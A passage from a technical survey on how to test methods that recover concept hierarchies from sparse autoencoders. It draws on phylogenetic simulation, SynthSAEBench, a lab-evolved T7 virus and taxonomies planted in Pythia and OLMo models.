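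Hill and colleagues had a bank of named concepts with known labels. For each named concept, they looked for the discovered concept that best separated images with the named concept from images without it. They scored the separation on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and accepted matches that scored above 0.7. A classifier they then trained on the discovered concepts averaged 0.80 for the matched ingredients and 0.79 for the matched variants.

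This procedure suits their purpose, but it would make a tree test too easy. It ignores discovered concepts that have no match, so a tool isn't penalized for reporting spurious ones. The bank also fixes in advance which parent each concept may belong to, so a latent for red apples under the wrong parent would count as unmatched rather than misplaced. A test of the hierarchy has to match latents to concepts without using their positions in the tree, and only then compare the links.

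The table shows how much work remains for each form of output.

| Form of output | Tools | What an experimenter must do before scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| List of parent-child pairs | Activation coverage or masked cosine similarity, applied to a plain, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAE | Choose a threshold, delete shortcuts and leave each latent with one parent. The result is a forest over latents, which needs the steps in the next row. |
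| Forest over latents | The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues; Tree SAE | Match latents to planted concepts, set a rule for concepts with no latent or several, and join the separate trees under one root. |
| Tree over named concepts | Agglomerative clustering, neighbour joining, Concept Trees | Add a root to a neighbour-joining tree, and check that the comparisons behind a Concept Tree fit a single tree. Internal nodes have no latent, so the score can cover only how the leaves group. |

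## Generating activations from a known tree

The most direct way to get a known tree is to invent one and generate data from it. Biologists do this by simulating evolution, and *SynthSAEBench* does it for SAEs by generating artificial activations. The two kinds of generator encode the tree differently, so a tool that succeeds on data from one may fail on data from the other.

### Simulated evolution

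A program that simulates evolution generates a tree, gives the root a state, and lets the state change at random along each branch. It then deletes everything except the states at the leaves, which are the only input to the method being tested.

In the simplest model, the state is 0 or 1, and each branch has one flip probability, the chance that its two ends have different states. For example, the animal half of the earlier tree, with its two dogs and two cats, has six branches, and each could have a flip probability of 0.1.

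Suppose the root starts at 0 and the only flip is on the branch to "dog". Both dogs then end up with 1 and both cats with 0. A trait with a state at every leaf is called a character, and this one shows the true grouping. But if the flips are instead on the branches to the poodle and the Siamese, those two share a 1, and the character suggests a wrong grouping.

Two leaves differ when an odd number of flips lies on the path between them. The poodle and the beagle are two branches apart, so they differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a path of any length,

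P(two leaves differ) = ½ [1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)…]

with one factor for each branch on the path. The poodle and the Siamese are four branches apart, so they differ with probability ½(1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.295. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The quantity −ln(1 − 2P) is 0.446 for the two dogs and exactly twice that, 0.893, for a dog and a cat. Distances that add up along the branches are what neighbour joining needs, so with enough characters it will find this tree, even if the branches have different flip probabilities.

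A single character can mislead, so simulators generate many of them independently. In 1,000 characters, this tree produces on average:

| Pattern at the leaves | Characters |
|---|---|
| All four leaves have the same state | 541 |
| One leaf differs from the other three | 295 |
| Dogs have one state, cats the other | 131 |
| Poodle and Siamese have one state, beagle and Persian the other | 16 |
| Poodle and Persian have one state, beagle and Siamese the other | 16 |

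More than four fifths of the characters carry no information about how to pair the leaves. Among the rest, characters that support the true pairing are about eight times as common as those that support either wrong one.

The root's position cannot be inferred from the simulated data. A flip is equally likely in both directions, so if the root starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, moving it elsewhere on the tree does not change the distribution of patterns.

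### Standard simulators

Biologists rarely need to write such a program. Seq-Gen, a widely used simulator, takes a tree with branch lengths and a model of how sequences change, and returns one sequence per leaf. *AliSim* (Ly-Trong, Naser-Khdour and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster program that handles DNA, proteins and two-state characters like those above. It generates a sequence at the root, then derives each node's sequence from its parent's. It generated a million sequences of 30,000 positions in 1.4 hours using 1.3 gigabytes of memory, while Seq-Gen took 2 hours and 56 gigabytes.

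AliSim can also generate the tree at random. In one option, the user specifies only the number of leaves. In another, the user sets the rates at which lineages split and die out. Such trees are irregular, with both large and small clades, so a method cannot do well just by favouring one shape.

To check AliSim, Ly-Trong and colleagues in effect ran the full test that concept trees still lack. They simulated 287 data sets of 100 sequences each, reconstructed the trees with the program IQ-TREE, and measured the Robinson-Foulds distance to the true trees, which averaged 2.06. One wrong branch adds 2 to the distance, because a true split is missing and a false one replaces it, so the trees averaged about one wrong branch out of 97. IQ-TREE also chose a model of sequence change for each data set, and it ranked the true model first in only 52% of cases. Evidently IQ-TREE can reconstruct a tree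 almost correctly without an exact model of how the data arose. However, the conditions were favourable, because AliSim is an extension of IQ-TREE and uses the same collection of models.

AliSim can also estimate a tree and model from real sequences, then simulate new data from those estimates, including the pattern of gaps. This would be useful for concept trees because the simulated data resemble the real data in many respects, but their tree is known.

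### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark generates activations rather than sequences. Each node in its trees is a feature with its own direction. To produce an activation, the generator sets which features fire and how strongly, then adds up their directions.

Each feature has a target firing rate p. The most frequent feature has a rate of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, and the rates in between follow a power law, as word frequencies do. To decide whether feature i fires, the generator draws a number gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature fires if

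gᵢ > τᵢ, where τᵢ is the value that a normal draw exceeds with probability pᵢ

For a rate of 0.1, the threshold is 1.28. The draws are normal so that they can be correlated, which makes some features tend to fire together while each keeps its own rate. If the draws were independent, tossing a weighted coin for each feature would be a simpler way to get the same result.

The generator correlates features by drawing 25 random numbers that all features share, which avoids a full table of about 268 million correlations for 16,384 features. Each feature responds to the shared numbers with its own 25 random weights. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shared numbers account for about a quarter of the variance of a typical draw, and two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. These correlations don't depend on the trees, so they add mild noise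 for a tool that looks for a hierarchy in firing patterns.

A feature that fires gets a strength from a normal distribution, with any negative value set to zero. The mean strength falls from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest. The hierarchy then enters through three rules, which the generator applies in this order:

1. If the parent is silent, the child becomes silent too.
2. If several children of one parent would fire, the generator picks one at random and silences the others. An animal can be a dog or a bird, but not both.
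3. The child's strength is multiplied by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength. When "dog" is unusually strong, "poodle" is too.

The first two rules make children fire less often than intended, so the generator raises their rates in advance. Suppose a parent has a rate of 0.2 and each of its four children should have a rate of 0.02. With no correction, the first rule alone would reduce a child's rate to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. The generator therefore divides by the parent's rate, which gives 0.1. It then allows for competition among siblings by multiplying by

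1 + (sum of the other siblings' rates) / (parent's rate) = 1 + 0.06/0.2 = 1.3

so the child is drawn with probability 0.13. Working through the rules with independent draws gives a final rate of about 0.021, slightly above the target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correction as approximate, and they found that it brings the rates much closer to their targets.

Finally, the generator sums the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, as in the linear representation hypothesis, and adds a small fixed offset. The directions all have length 1. They start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them further apart. The optimisation doesn't use the trees, so the direction for "poodle" is no closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "tulip".

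### The standard configuration

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. Its activations match those at layer 10 of Pythia-160M in length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The hierarchy consists of 128 separate trees. Every node above the lowest level has four children, and the leaves are three steps below the root, so each tree has

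1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features

and the 128 trees have 128 × 85 = 10,880. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. All the trees have the same shape, unlike the random trees of evolutionary simulators. This favours any tool that happens to assume four children per parent.

The recommended SAE, with 4,096 latents, is too small to recover whole trees from this forest. Its size is meant to reflect real models, whose SAEs also have fewer latents than the models have features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. These include the top three levels of all the trees, which hold 128, 512 and 2,048 features, but only 1,408 of the 8,192 leaves, so even a perfect SAE of this size would miss most of the leaves. A test of whole trees would therefore need a larger SAE, or planted trees cut back to the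 number of features this SAE can learn.

### Scores and results

The benchmark has two main scores for the quality of the latents. The first pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing whose directions have the highest total cosine similarity, and reports the average cosine similarity of the pairs. A perfect SAE scores 1.

The second score, F1, compares firings. It takes each latent's best-matching feature and computes precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really active) and recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches). F1 combines the two:

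F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.75 has an F1 of 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million activations each. They varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45 and used five random starting points per setting. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures of latent quality, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on both latent measures. The results hardly varied between starting points.

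For comparison, they trained a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true firings as labels. These classifiers averaged 0.974. The firings can therefore be recovered almost fully from the activations, and the best SAE's shortfall of about 0.09 reflects what it failed to learn without labels.

Matching pursuit seems to reconstruct so well because it uses accidental overlaps between directions, without finding the underlying features. When an experiment fit the same features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance even though its latents matched the features less well. The other designs explained less of the variance.

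The designs ranked in the same order when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used deeper trees, with two children per node and a depth of six. This matters because the standard trees may suit the Matryoshka SAE unusually well. Its nested SAEs had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the standard trees have 128, 512 and 2,048 features. Most of these sizes no longer match in the deeper trees, but the number of roots is still 128, the same as the number of latents in the innermost SAE.

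The ranking is less secure than this agreement suggests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on the same benchmark, and the Matryoshka SAE came last. With 100 active latents, it scored 0.38, against 0.83 for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input. Korznikov and colleagues used different training settings and a different score, the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent, which lets one latent count as the match for several features. It is unclear which of these differences reversed the order.

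Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data with no hierarchy, using 3,200 features that fire independently in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%. An SAE that fails on planted trees may therefore be failing for reasons unrelated to trees, and testing it on the same features without the hierarchy would be a useful comparison.

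The F1 of 0.88 is no longer the record. Chanin's post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, worked on the benchmark in a loop, devising changes to the SAE, testing them and writing up the results. Claude raised F1 to 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and the average cosine from 0.78 to 0.84. It independently found a 2010 paper on a related problem and used an idea from it. In a comment under the post, another researcher reports reaching an F1 of 0.989 with a different method that Claude agents found.

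These gains may not carry over to real models. Chanin suspects that part of the improvement is specific to this synthetic model, and first tests on language models gave mixed results. The gains do show that an SAE can detect the planted firings about as well as a supervised probe. Recovering the directions is harder, since even when Chanin gave an SAE of this size the true firings and trained only its directions, the average cosine reached about 0.87.

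Planted features can also show that a score is bad. Chanin built an SAE directly from the true features and scored it with artificial versions of tests that researchers use on real models. On one test, which measures how well deleting latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier, this perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. A score for concept trees should pass the same check before anyone relies on it.

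### Why these scores do not show whether the trees came back

Both main scores measure one latent or one pair at a time, so none of the published results shows whether a tool recovered any of the 128 trees.

If a tool had the true firings, activation coverage would give every parent a perfect score for its children, because a child never fires without its parent. Four siblings with similar rates share their parent's firings, so none of them can cover much more than a quarter of the parent's firings. Even the most frequent feature has a target rate of only 0.4, so it should cover about 40% of an unrelated feature's firings. Applying a threshold of 0.9 and then deleting direct links from grandparents to grandchildren would therefore return all 128 trees. Any mistake in a real test would then come from the SAE's latents, not from the search for links.

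A high average F1 does not rule out such mistakes. Suppose an SAE gets everything right except the 128 roots, and each root's latent does not fire when any of the root's children fires, which is complete absorption. If the children account for 40% of a root's firings, the root's latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. The average F1 over 4,096 latents would still be 0.992, higher than any result reported so far. But the root latents would cover none of their children's firings, so every tree would split into four subtrees and an isolated root.

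There is no evidence that the best SAEs fail in this way, but the average would not reveal it if they did. Running a coverage search on the trained latents and comparing the resulting forest with the planted one would settle the question. This would be quick, since a standard SAE trains on this benchmark in about 20 minutes.

### Two small planted trees

Two papers that introduced new SAE designs tested them on much smaller trees. Bussmann and colleagues planted 20 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature could fire only if its parent did, with a set probability for each link. On average, about 1.2 features were active. They trained a plain SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each, one for every feature.

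The plain SAE showed absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing and each latent lined up with one planted feature, with only small traces of others. The evidence is a heat map of cosines and a chart of activations, which make the absorption easy to see but don't score the tree.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts this experiment to test the matching pursuit SAE. Its tree has 11 parents, three of which have three children each, so there are again 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Every input contains exactly one parent. The three parents with children each appear in 20% of inputs. When one of them is present, each of its children appears with probability 0.2. An average input therefore contains 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.36 concepts. Parents and children have directions at right angles, while the experimenters can choose how much siblings' directions overlap.

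The paper uses two scores. One measures how far the overlaps between learned directions within a level differ from the planted overlaps, and the other measures unwanted overlap between levels. Both come closer to scoring a hierarchy than an average over single features does, but they compare directions rather than parent links.

The plain SAE and a variant called BatchTopK retained some of the overlap between siblings but mixed children with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE tended to keep the levels apart but failed in some runs. It also wrongly made siblings point away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap between siblings when siblings had a cosine of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlap only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the levels apart but lost the overlap.

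Matching pursuit did best in this small test but did poorly on features in SynthSAEBench, most likely because the benchmark is more crowded. The small test's 20 concepts fit into 20 dimensions without accidental overlap, so matching pursuit had none to exploit. SynthSAEBench has more than 21 features per dimension, and crowding made matching pursuit's latents worse in the experiment on overlap. The stopping rules also differed. In the small test, the SAE stopped once little of the activation remained, while in the benchmark it ran for a fixed number of steps, which could cause it to fit whatever little was left.

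Real models are surely crowded, so the larger benchmark is probably the better guide on this point. But it lacks the sibling overlaps that the small experiment was designed to study.

### Inherited states and permission to fire

In simulated evolution, leaves inherit states from their ancestors, so closely related leaves have similar states. In SynthSAEBench, a child feature inherits only one constraint from its parent, which is that it can fire only when the parent does. The parent's direction is unrelated to its children's directions, so the tree affects which features are active together and how strongly, but not which directions are similar.

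The flip model generates activations if we code its states as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. With a thousand characters, each leaf gets a vector with a thousand entries. In the example above, the expected cosine is 0.64 between the two dogs and 0.41 between a dog and a cat. Clustering methods and neighbour joining can use these similarities directly.

Activation coverage has less evidence to use, because each input is a single leaf and latents that each stand for one leaf would never fire together. Coverage could find "dog" only if the SAE first learned a separate latent for what the two dogs' vectors have in common. Even then, the planted tree would have no "dog" feature to compare it with, because the simulation discards the internal nodes.

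Coverage is well suited to SynthSAEBench. A child can fire only when its parent is active, so the firings also show which end of each tree is the root. *Tree SAE* and the hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues use the same rule as a gate, so their remaining difficulty is to put each child under the right parent. Masked cosine similarity should also benefit, because SynthSAEBench makes the strengths of parent and child rise and fall together.

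Clustering the planted directions, on the other hand, would return a meaningless tree, because siblings' directions are no more alike than those of strangers. Clustering average activations would work much better. Whenever a leaf fires, its parent, grandparent and root fire too, so the average activation for that leaf contains all four directions. Two siblings share three of the four. If all the strengths were equal and the directions at right angles, the squared distance between the averages would be proportional to

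- 2 for leaves with the same parent
- 4 for leaves with the same grandparent but different parents
- 6 for leaves that share only the root
- 8 for leaves in different trees

These numbers also equal the number of branches between each pair of leaves, if one extra node joins all the roots. Average linkage would recover the trees from a table of these numbers. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data if one clusters the columns of an SAE's decoder and the other clusters average activations.

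The reconstruction condition of *Tree SAE* raises a similar problem. It compares both latents with the true direction of the child's concept, so anyone who uses it on planted data has to decide first which direction counts as true. If it is the planted direction for "poodle", the "dog" direction is nearly at right angles to it, and every true pair fails. If it is everything the poodle adds to the activation, including its "dog" part, true pairs pass, because the sum of two directions of equal strength has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them. The paper uses a probe in place of the true direction, and this probe might pick up some of the parent's direction, because the parent is active in every positive example.

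It is not known which signal real models contain, and they may well contain both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they did not try to model any geometry of features beyond the overlap from crowding. A generator could combine the two signals by building each child's direction from its parent's:

child's direction = 0.8 × parent's direction + 0.6 × a new random direction at right angles to it

The result again has length 1. A parent and child would have a cosine of 0.8, siblings about 0.64, and leaves that share only a grandparent about 0.41, the same pattern as in the flip model. If SynthSAEBench's firing rules were added, the directions and the firing patterns would both reflect the same planted tree. An experimenter could then remove either signal, by replacing the inherited directions with random ones or by letting children fire without their parents, to see which one a tool depends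 on.

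## Training a network on data with a known hierarchy

Researchers who generate artificial activations choose whether to encode the tree in the directions, the firing patterns or both. In a real model, training determines the encoding, which may not resemble what either kind of generator produces. A tool could therefore pass every test on artificial activations and still fail on a trained network. A more realistic test is to plant the tree in the training data, train a network on that data, and apply the tool to the network's activations.

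### Tool failure and learning failure

The experimenter knows that the planted tree is in the data, but not whether the network learned it. If the tool returns the wrong tree, either the tool missed a tree that the network represents, or the network never learned the tree and even a perfect tool would not find it. For example, a network might memorise every fact about poodles and every fact about beagles without representing anything that the two have in common.

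When a tool does not find a planted group, the network's behaviour can provide independent evidence of whether the tool missed the group or the network never learned it. Suppose the training data include a new fact about poodles alone. If the network afterwards gives the same fact a higher probability for beagles than for tulips, something inside it must group beagles with poodles, and a tool that finds no such group has probably failed. If the network treats beagles and tulips alike, the missing group is little evidence against the tool.

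This check can mislead in either direction, because the grouping might arise in a layer the tool did not examine, or the network might represent a grouping that does not affect the outputs the experimenter measured.

### A virus with a recorded family tree

Biologists have run this kind of test on living organisms. In 1992, David Hillis and colleagues published an experiment with T7, a virus that infects bacteria. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, the team split one culture in two and kept one half as the outgroup, a separate lineage that shows where the root of the tree lies. They let the other half evolve, splitting each lineage in two every 400 generations until they had eight, and stored samples of the ancestor at each split. They then gave genetic data from the final lineages to other investigators without revealing the history.

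A chemical in the cultures sped up mutation so that the lineages would differ about as much as the organisms in an ordinary study. Bull, Badgett and colleagues (2003), three of whom had worked on the original experiment, describe the procedure in *Experimental Evolution Yields Hundreds of Mutations in a Functional Viral Genome*. The researchers let the virus grow until it had destroyed the bacteria in a culture, then moved a small sample to a fresh culture. After every five cultures, they continued the line from the descendants of a single particle, so the whole line inherited any mutation in that particle, even a harmful one. After 120 cultures, two of the lines had 404 and 299 point mutations in a genome of about 40,000 letters.

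The investigators reconstructed the branching order exactly. They also inferred more than 98% of the positions in the ancestors' DNA correctly.

The textbook includes an exercise with 23 positions that shows how a tree can be recovered from imperfect evidence. Fourteen positions each mark out one of the six true clades. At position 13, for instance, lineages A, C, D and E have a letter that all the others lack. Eight positions set a single lineage apart, so they do not help with grouping. Position 2 is misleading because lineages E and F share a letter there, although they come from opposite halves of the tree. The same mutation must have occurred twice.

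The planted tree was easy, with perfectly balanced branching and the same number of generations on every branch. In *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data* (2008), Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues bred T7 along a harder tree with 14 lineages, a less symmetric shape and branches of unequal length. They mapped where 36 enzymes cut the viral DNA, including the 34 that Hillis and colleagues had used, and sequenced 4,824 letters of DNA from each lineage.

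On all the sequences together, neighbour joining and most other methods got two of the tree's 11 internal branches wrong. Average linkage recovered the tree, although a statistical test had rejected its assumption that all leaves are equally far from the root. It did much worse on most single genes. Across all the sequence tests, average linkage was among the worst methods, and maximum likelihood, which looks for the tree that makes the observed data most probable, was among the best. On the enzyme data, the ranking was almost reversed. A method's success on a known tree can therefore depend heavily on which data from that tree it is given.

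Sousa and colleagues also checked whether simulation would have predicted these results. They simulated evolution 100 times along the same tree, using parameters estimated from the real viruses. Average linkage recovered the tree in 4% of the simulations, neighbour joining in 43% and maximum likelihood in 54%. On the real sequences, only average linkage recovered the tree. One branch that the other two methods both got wrong there was never wrong in the simulations. The real experiment is a single case, so luck may have played a part, but even simulations fitted to the organism predicted poorly which method would work.

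*Probabilistic Phylogenetic Inference with Insertions and Deletions* points out that a simulation may use a model of evolution that is unrealistic, or too similar to the one the tested method assumes. Macmillan Learning's *Figure 16.5 The Accuracy of Phylogenetic Analysis* adds that simple simulations usually leave out natural selection and changes in the parameters over time. Artificial activations have the same weaknesses, which is a good reason to test tools on trained networks as well.

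Real lineages can have a problem similar to a network failing to learn the hierarchy in its training data. If very few mutations occur along a branch, the DNA contains hardly any trace of it, so missing it may not be a flaw in the method. Sousa and colleagues suspect that one of the branches most methods missed had collected fewer mutations than planned. They could investigate this because they had also mapped the ancestors and could count the mutations on each branch.

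With stored ancestors, researchers can also test what a method infers about internal nodes. In *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction*, Randall, Radford and colleagues (2016) evolved the gene for a red fluorescent protein into 19 leaves with 17 known ancestors. Every algorithm they tested inferred the ancestral sequences with high accuracy, but the proteins encoded by incorrectly inferred sequences varied widely in their properties. An equivalent test for a concept tree would check the latent that a tool puts above a group, as well as the group itself.

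### Why training should produce a tree

A virus copies its ancestor's DNA, so its DNA carries a trace of its history. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a network trained on hierarchical data to carry a trace of the tree. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them, and derived formulas for how such a network learns a table of entities and their properties. The formulas predict that the network separates broad categories before narrow ones, and that it represents two entities more similarly the deeper the category they share. Sobotka and colleagues set out to test this theory.

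Sobotka and colleagues planted a tree small enough to work out the reason by hand. It has the same shape as the earlier example with poodles and tulips. Each of its seven internal nodes has two properties, and every entity inherits the properties of the three nodes above it. Two dogs therefore share six properties, a dog and a cat share four, and a dog and a plant share two.

A table with one row per entity and one column per property breaks down into a few patterns, each with a strength known as its singular value. To find the strength of the pattern that contrasts animals with plants, take one animal and add up the properties it shares with each animal, itself included: 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20. Then subtract those it shares with the four plants, 4 × 2 = 8. The strength is the square root of the result, 12. The same method gives the others:

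| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| What all eight entities have in common | √28 ≈ 5.3 |
| Animals against plants | √12 ≈ 3.5 |
| Dogs against cats, or conifers against flowers | √4 = 2 |
| One sibling against the other | 0 |

In a linear network with two layers and small, suitably matched starting weights, each pattern grows independently. If s is its strength and u is how much of it the network has learned so far,

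du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, it grows at a rate proportional to s, so the network learns strong patterns first. The contrast between animals and plants reaches half its final size in roughly 60% of the time that the contrast between dogs and cats takes, which matches the coarse-to-fine order that the theory predicts.

The patterns also determine how the hidden layer represents the entities. A dog and a cat agree on the first two patterns and differ on the third, while a dog and a plant agree only on the first. After training, the cosine between two entities' hidden representations is 1 for two dogs, 0.37 for a dog and a cat, and 0.14 for a dog and a plant. The two dogs have the same representation because no inherited property distinguishes them.

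Language models are far from this ideal case. They have non-linear steps and attention, and they learn from sentences instead of a clean table, so experiments are needed to test whether the prediction holds for them.

### Planting a taxonomy in a language model

Sobotka and colleagues tested it on Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a generator of pronounceable non-words to name both the entities and the properties, so a planted fact might be "bisder chubbles bragely". The models could not have learned anything about bisders beforehand, so any grouping had to come from the planted sentences. Thirty sentence templates varied the wording.

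The researchers resumed each model's original training partway through, for example at step 50,000 of 143,000 for Pythia-160M, and continued with the ordinary text that came next. For 5,000 steps, they replaced four of the 32 text sequences in each batch with planted ones. Three of these covered the three levels of the tree, and the fourth contained facts for the behavioural test. Planted text made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

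For the test, one entity received an additional property, the probe property, which its sibling never had in training. Each of the six entities outside this pair received a control property of its own. The researchers then prompted the model with the sibling's name and measured how probable it found each property:

induction advantage = average over prompts of [log p(probe property) − average of log p(control property) over the six controls]

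A positive value means that the model extends a fact to the entity's sibling more readily than to entities in other categories. To keep the comparison fair, the competing properties had the same verb and the same number of tokens, and differed only in an adverb. Ten of the 12 prompt templates did not appear in training. Each experiment ran three times, with new words and new positions in the tree each time.

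In both Pythia-160M and OLMo 2 1B, the facts in the training data became the most probable. The sibling's property came next, well above the control properties. When the researchers left the shared properties out of the training data, the gap between the sibling's property and the controls disappeared. That data still included facts about individual entities, so the shared properties must have caused the grouping.

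However, the test checks only part of the tree. It uses one pair of siblings and averages all six controls together, although two come from the pair's nearest relatives and four from the other half of the tree. If the test entity is a beagle, the score shows that the model groups it with the poodle, but not that it places dogs closer to cats than to plants. Averaging the two sets of controls separately would test that too.

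### When the model does not learn the tree

The other experiments by Sobotka and colleagues show that, in practice, models can fail to learn or retain a planted hierarchy. When they planted sentences more sparsely in preliminary runs, the models did not even memorise the facts. After they stopped planting sentences at step 5,000, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps. Someone who trained a model further without planted sentences before applying a tool might therefore be testing the tool on a model that had already lost the tree.

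Unexpectedly, the induction advantage also fell as models trained on the same planted data grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 to 7 billion in OLMo 2. The researchers' explanation is that a large model can memorise each fact quickly and has less need to represent what the entities share, and larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. More ordinary training before the planted sentences generally strengthened the grouping. If a tool finds the hierarchy in a small model but not in a large one, the cause may be a weaker hierarchy in the large model rather than a fault in the tool, so each model needs its own behavioural check.

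A model can also have more than one tree. In one experiment, models learned one taxonomy and then a second that regrouped the same entities. They gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. In another experiment, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B learned one grouping in training and were then given prompts with examples that implied a different one. With more examples, the models came to follow the prompt. Activations from such a prompt might reflect the prompt's tree instead of the planted one, so a test should use neutral prompts.

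Regrouping the same entities could also test the tool. The tree the tool recovers should change when the planted tree does, even though the entities' names stay the same.

### Recovering the tree by matching

To recover the tree, Sobotka and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each entity's name. They used layer 8, which is two thirds of the way through Pythia-160M and halfway through OLMo 2 1B. They then applied Matching Affinity Clustering, which works in rounds:

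1. Start with each entity as its own cluster.
2. Compute the average cosine distance between the members of every two clusters.
3. Divide all the clusters into pairs so that the sum of the distances within pairs is as small as possible, and merge each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one cluster remains.

A procedure that pairs up all the items in each round can return only balanced trees, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the correct tree joins a poodle with a beagle, then adds a wolf, and then a cat. If the procedure joins the two dogs in the first round, it must also join the wolf with the cat, even though the wolf is closer to the dogs.

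The researchers chose the method because their planted tree is balanced, whereas standard agglomerative clustering usually returns unbalanced trees. This choice relied on knowing the answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model. Still, the method had to find the right one of 315 balanced trees, and it succeeded with OLMo 2 1B and came close with Pythia-160M. It failed on the same models before they were trained on the planted sentences, which shows that neither the algorithm nor the spelling of the names produced the match.

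The tree diagrams come from a single run, but across three runs the average cosine similarity between two entities rose with the depth of their shared category, as Saxe's theory predicts. Individual pairs could still break this pattern, so neighbour joining or average linkage might not return the same tree.

Another control would be to cluster the models that learned the entities without shared properties. These models learned the names but not the tree, while the untrained models learned neither, so this comparison would separate the effects of the two.

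### A larger tree from merging clusters

Real concept hierarchies are larger and less regular than a balanced tree with eight leaves. Brill and Carlson generate much larger and more irregular trees using percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies clusters of randomly filled sites on a grid.

The model's grid has many dimensions, and each filled site is a data point. Neighbouring filled sites form a cluster. The share of filled sites is set at the critical value, the threshold above which an infinite cluster appears. At this value, most clusters are small but a few are enormous, and the number of clusters of size s falls roughly as s^(−5/2). In so many dimensions, paths between neighbours almost never form a loop.

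The tree records how points merge into clusters. Each point starts as its own cluster. The links between neighbours then switch on one at a time in random order, and each link merges two clusters and creates a node above them. For example, if four points lie in a row, 1–2–3–4, and the links switch on in the order 2–3, 1–2, 3–4, the merges create the nodes {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, each inside the next. Because there are no loops, every link joins two separate clusters, so the tree is always binary.

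Each node and each point then receives a random value z from a normal distribution. The network sees only a point's position and has to predict

y = (sum of the z values on the path from the root to the point) / √(number of values on the path)

Points 2 and 3 share three of their four values, while points 2 and 4 share only the value from the root. This data is closer to simulated evolution than to SynthSAEBench, because each point inherits a value from every node above it.

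Simulating the grid directly would take too long, so Brill and Carlson arrange the points in random order around a circle, then repeatedly pick a point at random and merge its cluster with the next one along. They proved that this gives trees with the same distribution as simulating the grid. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points. In their data set with a single cluster of 200,000 points, a formula they cite implies an average of about 560 merges above each point. A balanced binary tree of that size would have about 18.

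Brill and Carlson trained a network with three blocks, similar to the feed-forward parts of a language model, on this cluster and on a data set with many clusters. It explained 94% of the variance in y for the single cluster and 88% for the data set with many clusters. This shows that the network learned the task, but it is weak evidence that it learned the tree, because copying the value of the nearest known point explained 94% and 86% without using any hierarchy.

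The stronger evidence comes from linear probes that Brill and Carlson trained to predict the nodes' z values from the network's activations. These probes had consistently lower errors than probes trained on the raw positions, so the network had made the values easier to read off. The advantage was smaller for nodes that cover many points, possibly because the positions alone reveal the broad divisions. There was no clear progression from layer to layer, so there was no sign that the network builds the hierarchy one level at a time.

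Brill and Carlson trained each of these probes on the true z values at one depth of the tree, which specify the points that belong together. A tool for an ordinary model has to find those groups without help, so the probes do not test discovery. They can help check whether the network failed to learn a node. If an SAE missed a node whose value a probe could predict far better from the activations than from the raw input, the SAE would probably be at fault. A successful probe still does not prove that the network uses the value, and Brill and Carlson say that confirming this would require interventions on the activations.

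They suggest looking for SAE problems such as absorption in networks trained on these data. This would be a demanding test of the tools because the trees are deep and uneven.

### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a computation, have been planting known answers for longer. Tracr (2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so its user knows exactly which parts do what. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain that such networks are a poor stand-in for real ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A tool might do well on them for reasons that do not apply to networks trained on data.

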